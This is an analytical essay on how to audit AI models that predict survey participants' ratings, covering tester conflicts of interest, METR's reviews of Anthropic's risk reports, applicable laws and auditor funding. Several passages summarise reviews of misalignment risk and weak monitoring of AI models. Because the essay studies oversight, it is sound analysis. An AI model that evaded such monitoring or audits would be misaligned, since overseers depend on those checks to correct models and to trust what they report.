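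Professional bodies are better suited to writing the rules for audits than to running them. AAPOR (2026) announced a new subcommittee on AI when it released its task force's report in May. A committee like this could define what a competent check of predicted ratings involves, or accredit the people who do it. If it also ran the audits, it would be judging products that some of its own members sell.

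A regulator has the most power but may have its own interests, since governments have views on how chatbots should behave. A public body may also be the organiser, in which case an audit by another arm of the same government would look much like a first-party check.

A panel of participants has the strongest claim to speak for the people whose ratings the model predicted, though it could easily leave out a minority. If the organiser draws 12 of the 2,000 participants by lot, the chance that at least one of them objects to chatbot companions is only 46 percent. Raising this to 90 percent would take a panel of 45. A smaller panel could instead reserve seats for people who gave unusual written answers. Panel members couldn't run the statistical tests themselves, but they could choose someone to run them.

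### What the existing testers have at stake

Some organisations have already tested simulated respondents, and most of them have an interest in the result. The Pew Research Center surveys real people, so a finding that simulation works well would have been awkward for it. Smith (2026), in *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, states the Center's belief that speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion. Pew guards against suspicion by publishing its methodology, its prompts, extra tables and every variable in the simulated people's profiles, so that a sceptic can rerun the study and look for unfair choices.

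Verasight has a more direct interest because it sells access to human panels, and its Senate test found that simulated voters did worse than polls. The main result is hard to attribute to bias, since Verasight froze its forecasts in advance and didn't control the returns. The subgroup comparison is more open to question. Its benchmark was the CNN Voter Poll, and Verasight says on its website that it is a primary data contributor to The Voter Poll by SSRS in 2026. If these are the same survey, Verasight judged the simulation partly against data it had supplied. The data could still be excellent, but readers should know about the connection.

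The company Artificial Societies has the opposite interest, because it sells synthetic research. Chidichimo and colleagues nevertheless found faults in all nine models they tested, which counts in their favour. However, those were general-purpose models from other companies, and a firm that sells specialised simulations loses little, and may even gain, by showing that ordinary models make poor respondents. The benchmark would be more persuasive if an outsider ran it on the company's own product.

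The team discloses a similar problem in the study. An OpenAI model condensed participants' self-descriptions and an Anthropic model checked the results, which could favour those companies' models when they answered from the condensed descriptions. An auditor of an extrapolating model faces the same risk if it uses the provider's model to sort or summarise participants' answers.

Verasight, which sells human survey panels, found that the gaps between groups were smaller among simulated voters than among real ones. Chidichimo and colleagues, who sell simulations, found that models gave a narrower range of answers than people do. These are different measurements, but both suggest that simulated answers vary too little, and commercial bias can't easily explain the agreement because the two sellers have opposite interests.

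Some interested parties refuse to use simulated data at all. In *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, 50+1 (2026), a poll aggregator that sells access to polling data, says it will exclude every poll with AI-generated respondents, including those that mix them with real ones. It argues that 50,000 simulated respondents contain no more information about the public than 500, because all of them come from the same model. This is a good argument against treating simulated people as a sample, but a weaker one against statistical calibration, which relies on real answers. Exclusion gives organisers a reason to disclose what they did, which few of the candidates in the table could force them to do.

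### Three ways to limit a tester's bias

Publishing the data lets other people redo the analysis, but it doesn't show which questions the tester decided not to ask. Registering the plan in advance helps, because the tester publicly records the questions, the model and the scoring method before seeing any results.

Without a registered plan, a tester can mislead without reporting anything false. Suppose there are five defensible ways to score a model, and their error estimates vary independently around the true error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A tester who reports only the lowest estimate will understate the error by about 2.3 points on average. That is more than the 1.9-point difference between the simulated voters and the polls in Verasight's test.

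The most convincing arrangement is a joint test by people who expect different results. In the running example, a survey institute and a simulation company could work together as follows:

1. Each chooses half of the statements that the 300 participants will rate.
2. They agree on one scoring rule and one simple baseline.
3. Each writes down what result would change its mind.
4. A university team collects the ratings, and all three publish the result whatever it is.

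If the model does well on both halves, the survey institute can't attribute the result to the choice of statements. If it does well only on the company's half, readers learn that the two sides disagreed partly about which statements make a fair test. But the institute and the company might both overlook the 100 objectors, whose views affect neither business, so the participants' panel should choose some statements too.

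### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic provides an unusually detailed public record of what an auditor could see and what the company could remove. That work concerned the risk of catastrophe from AI models, which requires very different evidence than a stakeholder consultation does. Its terms of access and publication are more relevant to auditing preference models than its findings are.

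In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Many of its criticisms concerned a survey about the use of the model, including its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR published both its verdict on the original text and an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes. An organiser's auditor should do the same, because people who read only a corrected report wouldn't know what the first version was like.

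The October reviewers had much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

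The organiser of a consultation might publish a low average error but withhold the cases in which the model badly misjudged someone. An auditor who has seen those cases can at least report that they make the result look worse, even if they can't be published for privacy reasons.

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

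Deeper access led to more redaction. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

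Anthropic redacted nothing from the review with narrow access and a great deal from the one with deep access. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an auditor's independence, since the company has nothing to remove if the auditor sees nothing sensitive. Whether the auditor may describe what is missing is a better indicator, and an organiser's contract should include that right. For the ban on companions, a table entry describing what was withheld might read: "The model underrated the ban by about 40 points among objectors. The report includes average ratings and predictions for 15 people but omits their written answers, which the finding does not depend on."

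Some of METR's conclusions were unfavorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November 5, METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR's findings prompted the statement, and METR had no power to require one.

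### When the company controls the evidence

The power to act on findings is of little use to an auditor who can see only what the company chooses to show. The clearest case is Meta's response to Japanese regulators who were searching its public advertisement library for scams. According to a 2025 Reuters report that Godinot and colleagues describe, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements they were looking for. Meta neither chose nor paid the regulators, and they had state authority, but they relied on a search tool that Meta ran. The company avoided both a crackdown and the cost of verifying its advertisers.

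A regulator overseeing a consultation would be in the same position if it tested the model only through the provider's service and the provider had not committed to the model's predictions beforehand.

Academic researchers have had different problems with access. Godinot and colleagues cite the 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the platform changed its algorithm without notice. Results from such a study may describe a temporary version of the system. They also mention platforms that repeatedly delayed or never provided access that they had promised or that the law required. Some of the data that platforms did provide contained errors that undermined published work.

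An organiser's contract could limit delay by giving the organiser ten days after the run to hand over the logs, allowing the auditor to announce missed deadlines publicly, and barring the organiser from adopting the slate until the audit is complete. The last condition matters most, because a company that has already trained its chatbot on the new rules has little reason to hurry.

### Which laws would apply

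*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists laws that require audits or assessments of automated systems. Most were written for other purposes, so the last column below is a judgement about how each would apply to an extrapolating model.

| Law | Who does the checking | Would it reach an extrapolating model? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | An independent auditor, before first use and then yearly | Only if an employer used it in hiring or promotion |
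| EU Digital Services Act | An independent auditor, yearly | Only as part of a very large online platform or search engine |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | The provider or an approved outside body | Probably not, unless its use falls into a listed category |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | The language model underneath, but probably not the organiser's prompts or slate |
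| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation itself, with data protection authorities able to investigate | Yes, where it covers the participants' personal data |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The federal institution that uses the system | Only if a federal body used it for an automated decision |

New York's law sets a precise audit requirement, but the same test could miss important errors in an extrapolating model. The auditor must test whether a hiring tool affects demographic groups differently, and the employer must publish a summary. An extrapolating model could pass this test by predicting the same average rating for every group, even where the groups disagree. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation, which may be less than the cost of an audit unless the violations add up.

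Both the New York law and the Digital Services Act require an independent auditor, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* classes these auditors as external because the audited organisation hires them. The Digital Services Act bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also allows fines for violations of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, which gives platforms a much stronger reason to comply than New York employers have.

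The Digital Services Act could cover the system behind Community Notes, because the social network X counts as a very large platform. An auditor would check whether X had met its legal duties under the Act, such as assessing risks to society. A separate provision gives researchers special access to platforms' data, which they could use to study questions the regulators hadn't considered. Neither provision would apply to a consultation that a company ran on its own small website.

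The European Commission has the newest powers. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an organiser rents a language model to predict ratings, these powers apply to the company that built the model. The Commission could examine that model's safety, but none of the rules for general-purpose models is aimed at errors that arise from a particular prompt and consultation, such as a mistaken prediction about 100 people who dislike chatbot companions.

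The high-risk rules cover listed uses such as hiring, credit and systems meant to influence elections or referendums. A company's consultation on its chatbot rules is neither an election nor a referendum. A city that used predicted ratings to shape a binding referendum would be more likely to fall under the rules, and its lawyers would need to check whether it did.

Data protection law is more promising, though it exists mainly to protect people's information. A written answer about politics is sensitive personal data when an organiser can link it to a person. The GDPR requires the organiser to assess the risks before any high-risk processing and gives authorities broad powers to test compliance. People can also ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. A predicted rating attached to an identifiable participant would probably count as personal data, so participants could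 request the model's predictions about them.

Participants could use this right to run a small audit. In the running example, if 60 of the 100 objectors asked for their predicted ratings and compared them with their real opinions, the 40-point error on the ban would be obvious. The organiser couldn't know in advance who would ask. However, the volunteers wouldn't be a random sample, so they could show that the model had failed some people but not how often. The organiser could also avoid the requests by permanently separating the predictions from people's identities, which would also make it impossible to recontact participants.

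Outside these cases, the laws in the table would let a company use an extrapolating model without any check. For example, none of them would require a US company that consulted US adults about its own chatbot to test the predictions. Its auditor's access would depend on a contract.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

An organiser that hires its own auditor can start at once without anyone else's cooperation, but an auditor who fails the model may not be hired again. The organiser can reduce the pressure to pass the model by paying the full fee into a separate account before the run, giving up any right to dismiss the auditor or veto the report, and letting the participants' panel choose from a list of qualified teams. Paying for the human answers is unlikely to be the main difficulty, since 300 participants would cost $3,000 at $10 each for ten ratings.

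A pooled fund would remove the organiser's choice of auditor. Organisers would pay into a common account, and a lottery would assign an auditor to each consultation. Suppose there are 20 consultations a year and five qualified auditors, one of which is lenient. If organisers choose, the lenient firm could get all 20 contracts. With random assignment, it would get about four, whether or not it was lenient.

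Random assignment would also make the lenient firm easier to spot. When organisers choose their auditors, a firm's high pass rate may only mean that careful organisers prefer that firm. A lottery would give every auditor a similar mix of consultations, so their pass rates could be compared. If the lenient firm passed 18 of its 20 models over five years while the others passed 40 of 80, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

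The fund works only if it has enough consultations and auditors. If two of the five auditors had ties to a provider, only three would be left for its audits. Organisers that expected to fail could also decline to join, unless a law or a large customer required them to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a partial precedent, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in one pilot assessment of AI agents used inside their companies. A shared exercise makes a company's absence more noticeable. But METR ran the whole pilot, so the pilot didn't test random assignment.

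A regulator could rely on spot checks instead of auditing every consultation. US car makers check and publish their own vehicles' fuel economy, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the figures. Similarly, an organiser could publish its prediction errors for the whole sample and for each group, and a regulator could repeat the measurement for one consultation in ten. If these checks always caught false figures, the penalty would have to be more than ten times what an organiser gained by lying to deter it. This design better suits public consultations that lead to binding rules, because a legislature would have more reason to pay for it.

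In open replication, the organiser publishes its configuration and as much data as privacy allows, and anyone can recruit new people and test the model without being appointed as auditor. Critics and supporters can both take part, so the verdict doesn't depend on one tester's interests. But nobody has a duty to do the work, and a consultation that few people find interesting may attract no volunteers.

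Public data also often include too few respondents from small groups to test predictions about them. Chidichimo and colleagues used 20 public sources of human answers. In one pair of survey experiments, they looked for combinations of a question and a demographic group that had enough respondents to check. One experiment had a single usable combination out of 400, and the other had none. An open replication of the running example could easily confirm a low average error without measuring the error for the objectors.

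For one company consulting 2,000 people, the most practical choice is probably an auditor that the organiser pays and the participants' panel appoints, with the error figures and scoring code open to replication. A pooled fund would be better once such consultations are common. Until then, a lottery between two or three teams would add little, particularly if they all depended on the same few AI companies for access.

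### Can an audit lend legitimacy it hasn't earned?

An organiser that can say "independently audited" may persuade people to accept a slate they would otherwise have questioned. Most participants won't read the report, and the phrase doesn't show whether the auditor checked every group or only the overall average. In the running example, an auditor could truthfully certify an average error of 2 points even if the model missed the objectors' ratings by 40. The audit would make it harder for the objectors to complain.

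*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a version of this argument about METR, an auditor that many people in the field respect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants, and even says the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

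METR's published criticisms make it hard to dismiss the organisation as a rubber stamp, but it lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. An auditor that will need access again next year therefore has a reason to be cautious in its criticism, even if nobody makes a threat.

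The best reply comes from Cotra, an evaluator at METR, who argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Readers still have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they needn't trust its judgement. Open evidence also makes it easier to see which evaluators are competent, and harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

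Anthropic's November redactions show the limit of this reply, because readers couldn't examine most of the evidence that had mattered to METR. The reply works better for an extrapolating model. The central evidence is a comparison between predictions and people's ratings, and publishing it would reveal very little to competitors. Privacy is the main constraint, and publishing only averages over large enough groups can usually protect it. An organiser should find it hard to justify withholding those averages on commercial grounds.

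The auditor can also control how the organiser uses its name. The contract could forbid using the phrase "independently audited" on its own and require a short statement of the error for the worst-predicted group, the number of people that figure is based on and the checks the auditor did not perform. In the running example, the statement might read: "Predictions for people who object to chatbot companions were wrong by about 40 points on a proposed ban, based on 15 people. The auditor did not test for manipulation." A company would be unlikely to use this statement in an advertisement, but a participant could cite it to challenge the slate.

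Even a flawless audit would not answer the whole objection. An accurate prediction of someone's rating is not that person's consent, and 50+1 opposes synthetic polls partly because it believes polls exist to let people speak for themselves. An auditor can certify how closely the model matched the participants, but the organiser has to ask them before the first prediction whether they agree to let a model answer for them.
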